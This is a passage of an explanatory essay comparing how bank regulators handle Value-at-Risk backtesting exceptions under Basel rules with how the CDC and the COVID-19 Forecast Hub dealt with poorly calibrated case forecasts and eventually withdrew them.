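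Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, suggested that supervisors' one-sided penalties had contributed to the banks' caution. But the penalties can't easily explain all of it. Under a bell curve, a bank could nearly eliminate the risk of a penalty by adding 10% to its forecast, and even with fatter tails it would hardly need to double or triple the forecast.

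Manganelli also listed three causes that Berkowitz and O'Brien had identified. Banks included fee income in their daily results but not in their forecasts, which made losses look smaller. They added up the risks of different businesses in ways that ignored how gains in one can offset losses in another. And their models, which covered thousands of market prices, were hard to estimate. The current standard removes the first cause by excluding fees and commissions from the results that banks use in backtesting.

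### Excusing exceptions after a shock

A supervisor who applied the rule mechanically in a crisis would raise a bank's capital requirement by up to a third while the bank was losing money. The Basel Committee's *Application guidance*, which took effect in December 2019, shortly before the pandemic, left room for judgment, and the Committee wrote that it had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck". If a bank had five to nine exceptions, the supervisor was to presume that the multiplier should rise unless the bank could show that its model was sound. A bank didn't necessarily have to redesign its model after an unexpected burst of volatility, which nearly all models may fail to predict.

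Even ten or more exceptions could have an innocent explanation, because a single sudden change in markets can cause many in a short time. The Basel Committee suggested that a supervisor might then require only that the bank update its model as fast as possible, but it wanted supervisors to allow this only in "the most extraordinary circumstances".

This flexibility makes statistical sense, because ten exceptions from one shock are weaker evidence of a bad model than ten unrelated ones. But slow adjustment to shocks was the main weakness of the banks' forecasts in 2007 and 2008. A supervisor who excuses every cluster removes the penalty for that weakness, so requiring banks to update their models quickly matters more than the decision about the multiplier.

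### Withdrawing the forecast

For COVID-19, the CDC worked with the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a research group that combined forecasts from many teams into one. The CDC began posting the combined case forecasts in August 2020, for one to four weeks ahead. By November, as the winter wave began, the 95% intervals covered less than half of the outcomes across states and territories, even one week ahead (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024, *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*).

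The CDC at first kept publishing forecasts and added a warning. Its *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2020), dated 25 November, forecast 1.1 to 2.5 million new cases for the week ending 19 December. The agency also told readers that more outcomes than expected had recently fallen outside the intervals, and that the intervals might not reflect the full range of possibilities.

In September 2021, the Hub's leaders reviewed its record and found that the 95% intervals for cases, hospital admissions and deaths one week ahead had covered between 89% and 92% of outcomes (Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2021). Three and four weeks ahead, coverage for cases was below 80%, while coverage for deaths was still 88% at four weeks. These averages included periods of several weeks in a row when coverage of cases and hospital admissions was below 50%.

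Reich and colleagues chose an informal rule that a forecast was reliable enough to publish only if coverage never stayed below 50% for more than three consecutive weeks. One bad week could be chance, but repeated runs of low coverage in several waves pointed to a real fault. The Hub limited its official case forecasts to one week ahead and its hospital forecasts to 14 days. The rule was chosen after looking at the results, so forecasters did not know it in advance, as they would with the Basel zones. The CDC used its own criteria, which changed over time.

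Even the short forecasts then failed during the Omicron wave. In the last set that the CDC posted, in December 2021, case numbers fell outside the 95% intervals in most places at every horizon. Lopez and colleagues, who include CDC staff, say that repeated periods of low coverage during surges led the agency to stop posting case forecasts that month. In *COVID-19 Forecasts*, published on 26 January 2022, the US health department (HHS) cited "low reliability" at all four horizons. It said that officials would keep collecting and analyzing case forecasts but would not summarize them until performance improved for a sustained period. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub reports that it kept producing combined case forecasts until February 2023. Forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions, which had been more reliable or had other data to draw on, stayed public for longer.

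Withdrawal meant losing a combined forecast that was still better than a simple alternative. Lopez and colleagues compared it with a baseline that projected the latest week's cases forward with wide intervals. The combined forecast had the better average interval score whether cases were rising, peaking, falling or low. Only seven of the 22 individual teams beat the baseline for states and territories, and some teams' 95% intervals covered as little as 23% of outcomes. The team LNQ-ens1 came close to the stated coverage, but it stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave.

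The CDC could instead have published wider intervals. Reich and colleagues were starting to study recalibration in September 2021, but warned that it might make the intervals too wide to be useful for real decisions. Multiplying every interval's width by a single factor large enough for the surges would also have widened the intervals in quiet months. For a hospital planning for a surge, the options were a range that was probably too narrow, one that might be too wide to guide staffing, or no official case forecast. Lopez and colleagues advised decision makers to use a broad set of indicators, including hospital admissions and deaths, rather than rely on case forecasts alone.
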